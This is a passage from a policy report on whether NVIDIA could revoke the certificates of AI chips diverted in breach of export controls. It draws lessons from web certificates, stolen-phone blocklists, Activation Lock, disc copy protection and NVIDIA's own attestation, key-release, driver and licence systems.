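Some of the web's problems would be much milder for chips. Liu and colleagues found that a CRL entry takes about 38 bytes on average, so a list of the 466,000 chips in Epoch AI's median estimate of diversion would be about 18 MB. That is a lot for a phone loading a web page but trivial for a data centre, which would only need to download it once a day. Compression could shrink it further. In *Atlas* (2026), a design for internet-connected devices, a central service publishes a CRLite-style filter of each manufacturer's revoked device certificates. Gateways check the filter locally and cut off the devices on it. A chip maker could also easily correct the false alarms, because it has records of every certificate it has issued.

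Hard-fail is also more practical for data centres because they don't connect through networks like hotel Wi-Fi, which can block status checks. But if NVIDIA's status service went down for longer than its cached answers lasted, a strict verifier would start rejecting lawful chips.

Delay needs a closer look. The longest time for which a diverted chip can go on being accepted, called the exposure window here, is a sum of five parts:

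*exposure window = detection lag + decision lag + publication interval + validity of cached answers + time to next check*

The figures below are only an illustration:

| Part | Meaning | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Detection lag | From the diversion until someone has evidence of it | 30 |
| Decision lag | From the evidence until the issuer revokes the certificate | 7 |
| Publication interval | Until the next list or status answer includes the revocation | 1 |
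| Validity of cached answers | How long a checker may reuse a "good" answer it fetched just before that | 7 |
| Time to next check | From the expiry of that answer until the checker looks again | 1 |
| Total | | 46 |

This is a worst case, in which the checker fetched its old answer at the last possible moment. The web's engineering fixes mostly shorten the last three parts, which total nine days here. If answers lasted one day, as NVIDIA's do, the total would fall from 46 days to 40. But 30 days is probably optimistic for detection. In the criminal cases described earlier, investigators worked from records months or years after the shipments. If detection takes a year, the total is 381 days, and eliminating those nine days would reduce it only to 372. The best way to shorten the window is therefore to find diverted chips sooner. The exception is a chip that nobody ever checks, because the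 last part then has no limit and the window never closes, however soon the diversion is detected.

Late revocation is less harmful for chips than for websites. A thief with a bank's key can do most of the damage in an afternoon, but a diverted accelerator is valuable because it can compute for years. If the chip would otherwise run for four years, a 46-day delay before revocation takes effect gives its holder about 3% of that time, and a 381-day delay gives about 26%. Even a revocation that arrived after a year could deny the holder most of the chip's useful life, if somebody enforced it.

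Expiry limits the harm from a missed revocation on the web. In 2025 a website certificate could last at most 398 days, so even if every browser missed its revocation, it would expire within about a year. A chip's certificate has to last much longer unless the maker can renew it on chips that are already installed.

### Who gains when the check fails

Revocation on the web differs from revocation for diverted chips mainly in who benefits from the check. A browser checks certificates to protect its own user, and an outside attacker has to get into the connection to stop the check. The holder of a diverted chip gains when the check fails.

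Langley's argument is even stronger if the check runs on the holder's own machine. The holder doesn't need a fake hotspot, because one firewall rule will block the query, and soft-fail will then accept the chip. Pushed lists are hard to defeat on the web because an attacker has to keep blocking someone else's updates, but the holder can easily block their own indefinitely. Hard-fail helps only if the holder can't alter or replace the software that does the checking. Browser makers seldom face this problem, since few people would modify their own browser to accept revoked certificates.

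A chip's holder can't block a revocation check that somebody else makes from another network. Suppose a key-release service asks NVIDIA about a chip before handing over a customer's decryption key. The service is in much the same position as the person who receives a signed program by email in Langley's exception. Even a soft-fail check would catch most revoked chips, because the failures would be accidental. The holder also can't go to another issuer, as the website hijacker does, since only NVIDIA can certify an NVIDIA chip. The holder could still replay an old status answer if the service accepts answers forwarded by the holder's machine. The service can prevent this by sending the query itself with a fresh nonce, provided that NVIDIA's server includes the nonce in its signed reply.

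Revocation could work better for chips than it has in browsers, as long as the remote party checks for it. Browsers were slow to do even that. Liu and colleagues describe a deadlock in which site owners saw no point in revoking certificates because browsers rarely checked, and browser makers saw no point in checking because owners rarely revoked. Browser makers eventually eased the deadlock by using their power over certificate issuers to protect their own users. Clouds and tenants have no comparable reason of their own to refuse diverted chips.

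## Revocation of phones, media players and attestation keys

Several industries already refuse service to listed devices. Some of their schemes have made a listed device much less useful, while others have barely inconvenienced its holder. Much depends on who checks the list and what the device loses:

| Scheme | Who keeps the list | Who checks | What a listed device loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone blocklists | Network operators, through a shared registry | Each operator, if it chooses | Mobile service |
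| Activation Lock on iPhones | Apple, as a record of which account each phone belongs to | Apple's servers, when someone sets up the phone | Nearly all use of the phone |
| AACS on Blu-ray and HD DVD discs | The licensing body | Nobody needs to, because the disc's encryption shuts the player out | New films |
| HDCP on video cables | The licensing body | The player or other video source | Protected video |
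| Android key attestation | Google | Any app maker that chooses to | Access to that maker's app |
| Matter smart-home devices | The authorities that certify the devices | The app or hub that sets up the device | Some functions, if the user agrees |

### Stolen phones

Every mobile phone has an International Mobile Equipment Identity (IMEI), a number that belongs to the phone's modem and so stays the same when someone changes the SIM card. When a customer reports a theft, the network operator can add the IMEI to its equipment identity register, the database that controls which handsets may join the network. Operators share these reports through the registry of the GSMA, their trade association. In 2006 the British operators promised to block a stolen phone on every UK network within 48 hours of a report.

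Blocking a stolen phone has no effect on a network that doesn't check for blocked phones. GSMA's *Mobile Device Theft* (2025) reports that most operators in that period chose not to install registers, so thieves could resell stolen phones and reconnect them. Coverage is still thin. Mobile News' *Fighting Back* reports that 130 of about 800 operators contribute to the registry, and that some countries, such as Pakistan, run databases that aren't linked to it.

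In the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), Darren Scates, the technology chief of London's Metropolitan Police (the Met), described a test with about 4,000 stolen phones. The Met gave their IMEIs to Apple and Google and asked where the phones had reconnected. It concluded that about 75% of stolen phones leave the country, with 28% going to Algeria and another 28% to China or Hong Kong. Scates thought this was probably because blocking works fairly well in Britain but poorly in Africa and much of Asia. Another Met witness pointed out that smartphones are hard to buy legitimately in some countries, so blocking may be only part of the explanation.

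A foreign operator has little reason to refuse a stolen phone, because whoever is using it pays for service. A cloud company outside the reach of US export rules would likewise have little reason to refuse a diverted chip. Blocklists might be less effective against chips than against phones. The British list at least forces thieves to ship phones abroad, which costs money and gives the police a chance to intercept them, but a diverted chip has usually been shipped abroad before anyone lists it.

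Thieves can also change a phone's IMEI. Industry standards required makers to protect it against alteration, but early phones had no good way of doing so, and authorised repairers sometimes needed to rewrite it. Hackers made their own tools to change it, and GSMA says that setting every digit to zero may have been enough to get past some operators' registers. Makers have since improved their security. AI chips are less vulnerable to this because their identity depends on a secret key.

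It's hard to tell how much theft the blocklists prevent. Among operators that report to the registry, thefts have stayed at around 1% of active subscribers a year. But phones have become much more valuable, so theft might have risen without the lists.

### A lock on Apple's own servers

An iPhone must contact Apple's servers before anyone can set it up, whatever country it is in. Activation Lock, which Apple introduced in 2013, uses this step to tie the phone to its owner's account. A thief who wipes the phone still needs the owner's password to reactivate it. The lock turns on automatically with Find My, Apple's tracking feature, which over 90% of British users have enabled, according to Apple's *Written Evidence* (2025). The lock works even if the owner doesn't report the theft, and changing networks doesn't remove it.

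Even so, about 80% of the phones that Londoners reported stolen in 2024 were Apple devices. Some thieves watch the owner enter a passcode before snatching the phone, and others trick or threaten the owner into removing the lock. A locked phone can still be worth stealing for its parts. Apple extended the lock to some parts in October 2024, but a locked part still works in another iPhone, with reduced features.

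Apple believes the market in stolen parts may be large. But Dion Price, whose company Trustonic locks phones for operators and lenders, told MPs that only 7% to 9% of stolen devices worldwide end up as parts. The Independent reports that MPs were also sceptical of the phone makers' emphasis on parts, and cited a Metropolitan Police figure that 78% of stolen devices later connected to networks overseas. This suggests that thieves were getting past the locks on many phones, or that the locks were switched off.

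From October 2023 the Met asked Apple and Google to refuse cloud services to any phone on the IMEI blocklist. Apple worried that people would make false reports to get other people's phones blocked. It told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that over 1,000 people a month already impersonated its customers to obtain their data or delete their accounts. The Met had raised this concern with Vodafone, which saw no significant abuse of network blocking and could unblock a phone anyway.

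By June 2026 Apple had agreed to exchange information with the Met about stolen phones. It had also strengthened its Stolen Device Protection feature. Malwarebytes' *Stolen iPhones could soon be worth a lot less to thieves* (2026) reports that the feature now makes it harder for a thief to reset a phone or set it up as new. The Stratford Observer's *Police Push Tech Giants to Make Stolen Phones Worthless to Criminals* reports that the feature is on by default, and that the Met's commissioner said thieves were now reactivating only a minority of recently stolen phones. IBTimes UK's *Apple Kill Switch Makes Stolen iPhones Unsellable Worldwide* (2026) reports that reactivations fell by 60%. The Met's own announcement, *Met and Apple join forces to disrupt global criminal networks*, gives no percentage.

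Thefts have fallen as well. The Metropolitan Police's *Met seizes hundreds of stolen phones as thefts hit four-year low* (2026) reports 81,439 phone thefts and robberies in London in 2024 and 71,867 in 2025. The total for the first eight months of 2026 was 19% lower than for the same months of 2025. But the 2025 drop came before Apple's latest change, and the police were also making arrests, more than 700 in September 2026 alone, so the reactivation data are better evidence that the lock works. The Met also says that criminals increasingly pose as trusted organisations to get passwords from owners, as one would expect if phones had become harder to break into.

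### Keys that come with the disc

A disc player may never connect to the internet, so a film studio can't count on a server to refuse it. The Advanced Access Content System (AACS), the copy protection for Blu-ray and the defunct HD DVD format, solves this by putting the revocation on each new disc. The specification from AACS LA (2019), the licensing body, describes a "Media Key Block", a file from which only unrevoked players can obtain the key they need. In outline, it works like this:

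1. The licensing body gives each player a set of secret device keys. The sets overlap, following a tree in which each player is a leaf.
2. For a new disc, the body picks a media key and encrypts one or more copies of it. Every unrevoked player can open at least one copy, and a revoked player can't open any. To exclude a single player, the body needs only one copy, encrypted for everyone except that player.
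3. A player opens its copy and uses the media key to unlock another key, which decrypts the film.

A revoked player can't obtain the key it needs to decrypt new discs. It makes no status query that its owner could block, and keeping it offline doesn't help, because the revocation comes on the same disc as the film. Changing the player's software to ignore the revocation list doesn't help either, since the player still lacks the key. It can still play older discs, whose key blocks date from before the revocation.

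The design worked less well against people who kept finding new keys. In early 2007 a hacker using the name Arnezami extracted a key from an HD DVD player program. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) reported that the key could apparently decrypt every disc then on sale. The licensing body could have blacklisted the affected programs, but CITP's *Software HD-DVD/Blu-ray Players Updated* (2007) points out that this would have stopped law-abiding customers from playing discs. The body announced updated programs instead. According to CDRinfo, instructions for bypassing one of the updates had already appeared on a hackers' forum.

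Revocation also couldn't recover films that people had already copied, because copies of a decrypted film need no key. Computing power, unlike films, can't be copied and passed around. If an enforcer could deny a diverted chip something it needs for every job, the refusal would keep hurting the chip's owner.

High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP) encrypts video on the cable between a player and a display, and lets each device check that the other has a licence. New discs can carry lists of revoked HDCP keys too. The weakness was in how the licensing authority generated those keys. In simplified form, its master key is a secret symmetric table of numbers, *M*. A device with public key *a* receives the private key *Ma*, and a device with public key *b* receives *Mb*. When they connect, the two devices exchange public keys and each combines the other's with its own private key:

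*b · (Ma) = a · (Mb)*

The results are equal because *M* is symmetric, so the devices share a secret without sending it. But because the arithmetic is linear, anyone who collects enough key pairs can solve for *M*, as researchers pointed out in 2001.

In September 2010 somebody posted the HDCP master key online, and Intel, which designed HDCP, confirmed that it was genuine. The authority could still revoke any key it knew about, but the maker of an unlicensed device could now generate a new key that was not on any revocation list. Princeton CITP's *Understanding the HDCP Master Key Leak* called HDCP "a dead letter" for security. According to TechSpot, Intel told reporters that it still had legal remedies against any device that exploited the leak.

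The equivalent disaster for NVIDIA would be the theft of an issuer's signing key. The thief could certify new identities that were on no revocation list, and NVIDIA could stop this only by revoking the issuer's certificate, which would also invalidate the identities of lawful chips certified under it.

### Android keys and smart-home devices

An Android phone can use attestation to prove to an app's server that a key is inside secure hardware. *Trust but verify attestation with revocation* (Barnes and Willden, 2019) explains how Google publishes revoked attestation keys in a single file at a fixed web address. Google uses this file instead of the standard methods, CRLs and OCSP, because it found them too inflexible. The file marks each listed key as permanently "revoked" or temporarily "suspended". Barnes and Willden list four reasons for these entries, which cover leaked keys, compromised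 issuers, software flaws and replaced keys, but not theft of the phone.

Google publishes the file, but each app maker decides whether to check it. Android's verification library relies on the app maker to supply the list of revoked serial numbers, and its usage example contains an empty list. An app maker who copied the example unchanged would accept every revoked key.

Manufacturers used to put the same attestation key in a whole batch of phones, so Google can't revoke a leaked key without affecting the rest of the batch. A-SIT Plus' *Leaked Keyboxes* warns that many legitimate phones then fail attestation. NVIDIA avoids this by giving each GPU its own key.

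Google has since moved to Remote Key Provisioning, which it made mandatory with Android 13. The factory records only the phone's public key, and Google later issues short-lived certificates over the internet. XDA Developers' *Google’s Remote Key Provisioning will be mandated in Android 13* explains that a phone whose key has leaked can recover by getting a new certificate. Presumably Google could also cut off a phone by declining to issue one. But Google replaced the root certificate for attestation in 2026, and *Android Key Attestation Root Certificate Rotation (2026)* warns that servers that trust only the old root will reject most modern phones.

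Matter, a standard for smart-home devices such as lights and locks, lets the user decide whether to keep using a device whose certificate has been revoked. According to Deepakumar's *Matter and Certificate Revocation*, the authorities that certify devices have had to publish revocation lists since 1 September 2024. A shared ledger records where to find each list. The app or hub that adds a device to the home checks the device's status during set-up and may check again later. If it finds a revoked certificate, it can warn the user, who decides whether to let the device run with limited functions. This is reasonable for a counterfeit light bulb, because the buyer would probably want to know about it, but someone who had knowingly bought a smuggled chip would dismiss the warning.

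### Which of these conditions chips meet

Activation Lock and AACS seem to be the strongest of these designs. In each, one organisation controls something the device needs, and the device doesn't get it by default. After a reset, an iPhone won't work until Apple's server approves it, and a disc player can't show a new film until it derives the decryption key. Phone blocklists, by contrast, rely on hundreds of operators, and a phone that isn't on the list gets service automatically.

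NVIDIA is the only issuer of certificates for its GPUs and also writes their drivers, so it could be as effective a chokepoint as Apple. But a GPU doesn't need NVIDIA's approval to start, and its owner can keep using the software already on the machine, much as the owner of a revoked player can keep watching old discs. So far, the owner of a revoked GPU loses little except customers who insist on attestation. AACS, which delivers revocations to players on new discs, suggests that revocation could reach an offline machine through something new that its owner will want, perhaps a driver or firmware update.

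Activation Lock also relies on the owner of a stolen iPhone wanting it back and keeping the password from the thief. In several of the alleged smuggling cases, however, the company that bought the chips was part of the scheme and would have handed over any password with the servers.

Phones bought on credit are a closer parallel. A customer may leave the shop with a $1,000 phone after paying only $100, so the lender needs a lock that works against the buyer. Trustonic records the phones' IMEIs before they reach customers, and Price told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that it can then lock a phone within 30 seconds wherever it has a signal. For one client in Mexico, losses from fraud, theft and missed payments reportedly fell from 35% of financed phones to under 1% in 18 months. Price was describing a product that Trustonic sells, but the example suggests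 that a seller can keep control of a device after handing it to an untrustworthy buyer.

A similar lock on accelerators would need regular contact with NVIDIA, or it would fail in the private clusters where it mattered most. The GSMA warned in 2014 that centralised kill switches for phones could create a greater security risk than the one they addressed. Similarly, an attacker who took over NVIDIA's lock could shut down lawful data centres. Trustonic's system has to capture a phone when it is first switched on, so Price conceded that it could do nothing about phones already in circulation. NVIDIA would have the same problem with chips that smugglers have already taken.

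## Attestation verifiers and key-release services

NVIDIA's attestation software already includes a revocation check for AI accelerators. According to NVIDIA's *Releases*, the company opened its certificate status service for the H100 in July 2023 and extended it in August 2024 to the switches that link GPUs. The check is strict by default and fairly hard to fool, but it runs only when someone requests attestation from a GPU.

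### NVIDIA's check and its result

A customer can send a GPU's report to the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service, a verifier that runs in NVIDIA's cloud, or install a local verifier that runs most of the same checks. Either way, the GPU answers a challenge with a signed report, and the verifier then checks the certificates, their status and the measurements before it gives a verdict.

The status query contains its own nonce, separate from the one in the challenge. NVIDIA's OCSP server includes it in the signed answer, so a chip's holder can't replay a "good" answer from before the revocation. The reference values come in two signed files, one for the driver and one for the GPU's firmware. Each file has its own certificate chain, and the verifier checks the status of those certificates too. It also checks that the firmware fingerprint in the attestation key's certificate matches the one in the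 report. The verdict is a token, a small file that the relying party's software can read.

The token reports separately on the GPU's certificate chain, the driver file's and the firmware file's. For each chain, NVIDIA lists these status fields:

| Field | Possible values | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate status | Valid, expired, invalid or revoked | The verifier's overall finding |
| OCSP status | Good, revoked or unknown | The answer from NVIDIA's server |
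| Nonce match | True or false | Whether the server produced the answer for this query |
| Response valid | True or false | Whether the answer has a good signature from a trusted server |
| Revocation reason | A reason, or empty | Why NVIDIA revoked the certificate |

A "revoked" entry counts against the hardware only if it appears under the GPU's own certificate chain. If it appears under the driver file, NVIDIA has withdrawn that version of the driver, and the user can fix the problem by installing another version.

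Intel (2026) publishes a sample token for a server with Blackwell GPUs, the generation after Hopper. The token lists each GPU's certificate chain as expiring on 31 December 9999, the conventional date for a certificate that never expires. (The certificates for the driver and firmware files expire in late 2027.) So NVIDIA can't wait for a diverted chip's certificate to expire, as issuers of web certificates can. The token also contains an identifier that differs from one GPU to the next. A relying party could in principle use it to keep its own list of chips to refuse, even if NVIDIA never revoked them.

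### When the answer is "revoked", or never comes

NVIDIA's advice to replace a revoked GPU makes sense for a customer who rents it and worries about data security, but an owner with no data to protect can turn off confidential mode and keep using the GPU.

The error code and empty verdict mentioned earlier come from NVIDIA's guide to its older, Python-based software, but the current token format can carry a "revoked" status and a reason. The difference would matter if NVIDIA started revoking diverted chips, because a relying party that saw only the error couldn't tell a diverted chip from one with a leaked key.

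Browsers mostly accept a certificate when they can't determine its status, but NVIDIA's verifier rejects it. According to NVIDIA, the software retries after a network error, and if the error persists, it abandons the check and returns an error code. Under the default settings described in NVIDIA's *Evidence Policy*, the verifier accepts only a "good" response with a matching nonce, so an "unknown" response also fails.

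When the nonce is on, the verifier needs a new OCSP response for every check, so a revocation takes effect the next time anyone checks the chip. This may be slow for operators who run very many checks, so NVIDIA lets operators turn the nonce off and reuse stored responses. NVIDIA's *OCSP Client* keeps a stored response until its next update is due, or for a shorter time if the operator sets one. An operator who chose one hour, instead of the 24 in NVIDIA's published example, would learn of a revocation at most about an hour late.

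An issuer can lift a hold on a certificate, so a hold would be a natural first step while investigators work out whether somebody has diverted a chip. The verifier rejects certificates on hold by default, but an operator can set it to accept them. NVIDIA's *Attestation SDK APIs* describes this setting only for the certificates behind driver and firmware files, where a hold marks early-access software. The description in NVIDIA's newer software is more general, and it isn't clear whether the setting would also let through a GPU whose own certificate was on hold. If it would, an operator who had turned it on to test a new driver would also be accepting suspended chips, probably without meaning to. The token contains a warning field for holds, so a relying party that checks the field could still catch them.

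### Other verifiers, same status data

An operator can avoid NVIDIA's remote verifier by using the local verifier, which compares the measurements on the customer's own machine. Avoiding NVIDIA's status data is much harder, because the local verifier still uses the company's cloud for reference files and OCSP certificate-status checks, according to NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier*.

Intel Trust Authority, the verification service that Targon uses, has the same dependence. It checks the evidence from a server's Intel processor itself, forwards the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA, and puts NVIDIA's result inside its own token. If NVIDIA's service is down, Intel issues no token, and it advises customers to write software that tries again. Intel's optional local GPU verifier removes the live call to NVIDIA's remote verifier but still needs NVIDIA's status data. Red Hat, which sells business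 software built on open-source projects, has a key-release product that also relies on NVIDIA's remote service, as Red Hat's *Chapter 1. Discover* explains.

This is convenient for export enforcement. If NVIDIA revoked a chip, customers of Intel and Red Hat would start refusing it without either company having to keep a list of revoked chips or take a position on smuggling.

Some sites can't contact NVIDIA during a check because they keep their machines off the internet or must keep data inside a country. NVIDIA offers these sites Trust Outpost, which stores reference files and status answers on the customer's premises. NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* says that access requires an agreement with the company, and NVIDIA's *Trust Outpost (Optional)* adds that the customer needs a subscription and a key to log in to NVIDIA's services.

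A stored OCSP response can't contain a nonce that the verifier has just generated, so Trust Outpost presumably works with the OCSP nonce switched off. If its responses last 24 hours, like the one in NVIDIA's example, the site must collect a new batch every day. If a site stopped collecting them to miss a revocation, all its chips would soon fail attestation, as long as its verifiers enforced the expiry times, but the site could also stop attesting altogether.

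NVIDIA also announced that from 15 August 2025 its attestation services would require an API key, a code that identifies the caller's account. It said it would slow down requests without a key, which suggests that it did not plan to block them. On its page of June 2026, Intel still describes the key as optional but strongly recommends one for production use. One key covers the remote verifier, the status service and the reference files, according to NVIDIA's *Authentication Key Generation*.

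Such keys could help investigators, since NVIDIA could link a query about a missing chip to a named account. But the account might belong to a tenant or the operator of a key-release service who knows nothing about the smuggler, so investigators would have to trace the smuggler from there.

### How an encrypted model stays locked

A key-release service can refuse to release a key based on the verifier's result. Targon uses one to protect its customers' virtual machines, while NVIDIA's *Introduction* promotes an arrangement for AI developers that want to run their models on customers' own machines. For example, a bank buying a model might not want to send client records to the developer's cloud, and the developer might not want the bank to copy the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

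NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* sets out twelve steps for a case like this. The main ones are:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and sends the bank the encrypted file. It keeps the key and writes a policy, which says which software and hardware may receive it.
2. The bank starts a confidential virtual machine, a walled-off part of the server whose memory the bank's own administrators can't read, and assigns a GPU to it.
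3. Software inside the virtual machine asks the developer's *key broker* for the key. The broker's side supplies a fresh nonce.
4. The virtual machine gathers signed evidence about the processor, the GPU and its own software, all tied to that nonce, and sends it back.
5. A verifier working for the broker checks the evidence against the reference values and the policy, and checks the status of the certificates.
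6. If everything passes, the broker sends the key over a secure channel. The virtual machine decrypts the weights inside its protected memory and starts answering requests.

If a company bought the server from a smuggler and NVIDIA has revoked the GPU's certificate, the steps are the same until the verifier checks the certificate with NVIDIA and receives the status "revoked". The broker then doesn't release the key, so the company can't decrypt the file.

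Cutting off the status data doesn't help the company. NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* says verification should fail when revocation data is missing or out of date, and the workload should not start if the key service is down. Trustee, an open-source key-release service that many of these designs use, also denies requests without valid evidence by default, as NVIDIA's *Attestation* explains.

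One weakness is that the broker usually decides whether to release the key when the virtual machine starts. If NVIDIA revokes the GPU after that, the key is already inside the server, and the model could keep running until the next restart. A developer could address this by requiring a new attestation every day and having the software inside the virtual machine erase the key if the check fails.

NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* for virtual machines puts the developer's keys and policy in a key manager on the customer's premises, so a smuggler's customer would control the building and network around the key manager. This seems riskier than running the broker in the developer's own data centre, especially if the verifier accepts stored status answers.

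Operators may also never have tested whether their systems refuse a revoked GPU. NVIDIA's acceptance tests for these systems cover expired status data, altered software and GPUs in the wrong mode, but none uses a revoked GPU. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* has a similar list of tests that must end in refusal, and it also omits revoked GPUs. The software should reject a revoked GPU, but an operator could pass every test on either list without confirming that it does.

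### What the holder loses and keeps

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* identifies two purposes for confidential inference systems, protecting a user's data and protecting the model. The holder of a revoked GPU loses access to any data or models that these systems protect for someone else.

One revoked GPU can also affect the others in the same server. Intel's service accepts up to eight GPUs in one request and gives an overall result for the batch. In one of Intel's examples, a GPU with mismatched measurements makes the overall result false even though another GPU passed. Intel's simplest sample policy checks only the overall result. A revoked GPU would presumably make that result false too, at least until the holder removed it from the batch.

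After revocation, the holder of a diverted accelerator can still use it for anything that doesn't depend on somebody else's secret. That includes private training, renting to less careful tenants, and running any model whose weights the holder already has in readable form. These uses probably cover most of what a large AI company would want from smuggled chips. Such a company might also struggle to buy a protected model, since the developer would want to know who its customer was.

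A relying party that enforces attestation may still leave a way around it. NVIDIA FLARE is software that lets several organisations train a shared model without pooling their data. *Confidential Computing*, part of NVIDIA's documentation, describes a setup in which every participant checks the attestation tokens of all the others, and the whole system shuts down if one fails. But the check skips any site that hasn't turned on confidential computing, so a site with a revoked GPU, which would stop the project in confidential mode, could run in ordinary mode without anyone checking its GPU. To keep out diverted chips, a relying party must also refuse unattested ones.

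### Intel and AMD processors

In the bank example, the broker requires evidence from the server's main processor as well as from the GPU. Intel says attesting the GPU alone isn't a complete solution, because the processor sets up the encrypted channel to the GPU and controls what passes through it. Intel and AMD processors have their own attestation keys, and both companies can revoke the certificates for those keys.

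Intel publishes certificate revocation lists, and its sample token contains fingerprints of the lists that the verifier used. Intel also grades each processor by whether it has the latest security updates. The processor in the sample is graded "OutOfDate", with six security advisories listed, but Intel still issues the token and lets the relying party decide whether to accept the processor. AMD also publishes revocation lists. It derives the key that signs a processor's reports partly from the firmware version, so an update gives the processor a new key, and relying parties can reject reports from old firmware.

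These measures are aimed at leaked keys and known security flaws. Still, a smuggled server contains processors as well as GPUs, so if Intel or AMD revoked a processor's certificate, key release would fail on that server even if NVIDIA did nothing. The holder could then move the GPUs to another server, which would be inconvenient but would hardly stop someone able to smuggle them. Researchers have also published physical attacks on attestation hardware, so a skilled holder may be able to bypass these checks altogether.

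### Which chips, and how many

*NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), an independent study that had to piece together much of the design because NVIDIA publishes few specifications, says *confidential mode* began with the Hopper generation. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* lists the GPUs that its current software supports: the H100 and H200 (Hopper), and the B200 and a server version of the RTX Pro 6000 (Blackwell). Red Hat (2026) expects support for Rubin, the next generation. The A100, which also turns up in smuggling cases, isn't on the list. It belongs to Ampere, the generation before Hopper, which NVIDIA's token format still mentions.

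There seems to be no public figure for the share of GPUs whose users ask for attestation, but it is probably small. NVIDIA's main open-source design for key release reached general availability only in May 2026, and Red Hat's version for GPUs was still a preview. Confidential mode also has drawbacks for a cloud company. The company can't split one GPU among several tenants while the mode is on, it must set up every GPU in the server for that mode, and production use needs a paid licence.

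NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* names adopters including Apple, for the servers behind some of its AI features, and the speech-recognition company Deepgram. Dell and SpaceXAI use the technology to protect model weights on customers' premises, which is similar to the bank example. If a customer's GPUs were revoked, the customer might be unable to open the protected model but could still run a different one that needed no key.

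## Drivers, firmware and licence servers

Even an owner who never requests attestation needs NVIDIA's software to start the GPU, so start-up is the one point where every user of a chip could be checked. NVIDIA has no known revocation check at start-up, and any check it added would have to run on a machine that the chip's holder controls.

### What happens at start-up

The GPU's firmware runs first. Under a process called secure boot, a security device checks that NVIDIA signed the firmware before the GPU can load it, and the GPU won't boot if the signature is wrong. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) quotes NVIDIA's description of secure boot for one version of the H100, and that description also mentions rollback protection. Rollback protection typically stores the oldest firmware version the GPU will accept in a counter that can only go up, so an owner can't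 return to anything older.

The driver runs on the host, the computer that contains the GPU. It finds the GPU, sets up its memory and passes it work from other programs. Most AI software uses NVIDIA GPUs through CUDA, the company's programming platform, which needs NVIDIA's driver.

### A driver that checks for revocation

A driver with a revocation check might go through these steps each time the machine starts:

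1. It sends the GPU a nonce to sign, so that other software on the host can't pass off a different chip's certificate.
2. It finds the latest list of revoked chips, either by downloading it from NVIDIA or by opening a copy that came with the driver. At about 18 MB for Epoch AI's median estimate of diverted chips, the list would fit easily into a driver package.
3. It checks NVIDIA's signature on the list and makes sure the list is recent.
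4. It searches the list for the serial number of the GPU's certificate.
5. If the number is there, it shows the reason for the revocation and leaves the GPU switched off.

The third step is the hard one because the owner can set the host's clock. A signed list can carry an expiry date, but the driver has to compare that date with a clock. If the list expires on 1 June, the owner can keep the host's clock at 31 May so that the driver still accepts the list.

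A live revocation query with a nonce doesn't depend on the clock, but the owner can cut the connection. A driver that soft-fails would then start the GPU anyway, while one that hard-fails would also stop GPUs from starting in lawful data centres that keep their machines off the internet.

A revocation list packed inside the driver works offline, but it omits any chip revoked after NVIDIA builds the package. If NVIDIA releases a driver on 1 March and revokes a chip on 15 March, the chip will start normally until its owner installs a later driver. The owner may eventually want a later driver because new AI software sometimes needs one, and the update would bring a new list, just as a new film brings a new key block to a disc player. But a careful owner would try the new driver on one GPU first and go back to the old driver if that GPU didn't start.

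### Ways round the check

NVIDIA can't recall drivers people already have, so a smuggler's customer could keep using one for as long as it supported the software they needed.

The customer also controls the host, so an administrator there can alter the driver or give it an old list. NVIDIA publishes the source code for the part of its Linux driver that runs in the kernel. If the check were in that part, a programmer could delete it and rebuild the driver. If NVIDIA put the check in a closed part instead, the programmer would have to alter the compiled code, which is slower. But somebody has to do that only once, and the altered driver can then be copied to 10,000 machines with little extra work.

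Removing a check from firmware is much harder. Anyone can edit a copy of the firmware, but the edit invalidates NVIDIA's signature, so the GPU won't boot from that copy. An attacker must find a flaw in firmware that NVIDIA has signed, steal NVIDIA's signing key, bribe an employee, or attack the hardware. Petrie thinks hardware attacks might need expensive equipment and would be difficult to repeat reliably on thousands of chips.

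Old firmware versions are still a problem, because a chip can run them until someone raises its rollback counter. Petrie proposes that NVIDIA raise the counter in the factory for new chips and ask existing owners to raise it when they install the update, with attestation to confirm that they did. If NVIDIA later found a flaw in the new firmware, it could fix the flaw and raise the counter again, but a chip that never received the fix could keep running the flawed version indefinitely.

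A firmware check would therefore apply only to chips that shipped with it or whose owners had agreed to install it. It would miss most of the chips already smuggled. Petrie suggests making the update a condition of the warranty or of easier approval for future purchases. Those are good incentives for a lawful data centre, but someone who bought banned chips from a smuggler probably has neither a warranty nor an approval to lose.

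### NVIDIA's existing licence servers

A revocation works only if it reaches the machine, and the owner can block any message that tells the chip to stop. A licence that lapses, like Rajaraman and colleagues' 5G leases, avoids this problem because the owner has to obtain a renewal. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that, for this reason, lapsing licences are the only reliable way to build a remote off-switch. Short-lived web certificates rely on the same idea.

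NVIDIA already does this with some of its software. According to NVIDIA's *License Server Overview*, one licensing system covers AI Enterprise, its package of AI software, as well as Omniverse, for simulation, and vGPU, which can share a GPU among virtual machines. The system has two main forms:

- *Connected*: NVIDIA hosts the licence server. A customer's machine leases a licence from it over the internet, renews the lease while it is working and returns the licence afterwards.
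- *Offline*: The customer runs the licence server in its own building and loads licences into it by hand. Since version 3.4 of the system, the files for these servers have been valid for three years from the day the customer downloads them, as NVIDIA explains.

A single machine without a network can also use a licence file stored on its own disk.

A licence running out has no serious immediate effect. A vGPU machine starts at full speed without a licence, and NVIDIA's *Client Licensing User Guide* describes a first loss of performance after 20 minutes and another after 24 hours. For some kinds of installation, NVIDIA has relied on the contract alone, without enforcing it in software.

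The system also defends against owners who wind back their clocks. A machine can't get a licence if its clock differs from the server's by more than 10 minutes. NVIDIA warns that this commonly affects customers whose clocks failed to change for daylight saving time, so even a sensible freshness check will sometimes lock out honest users.

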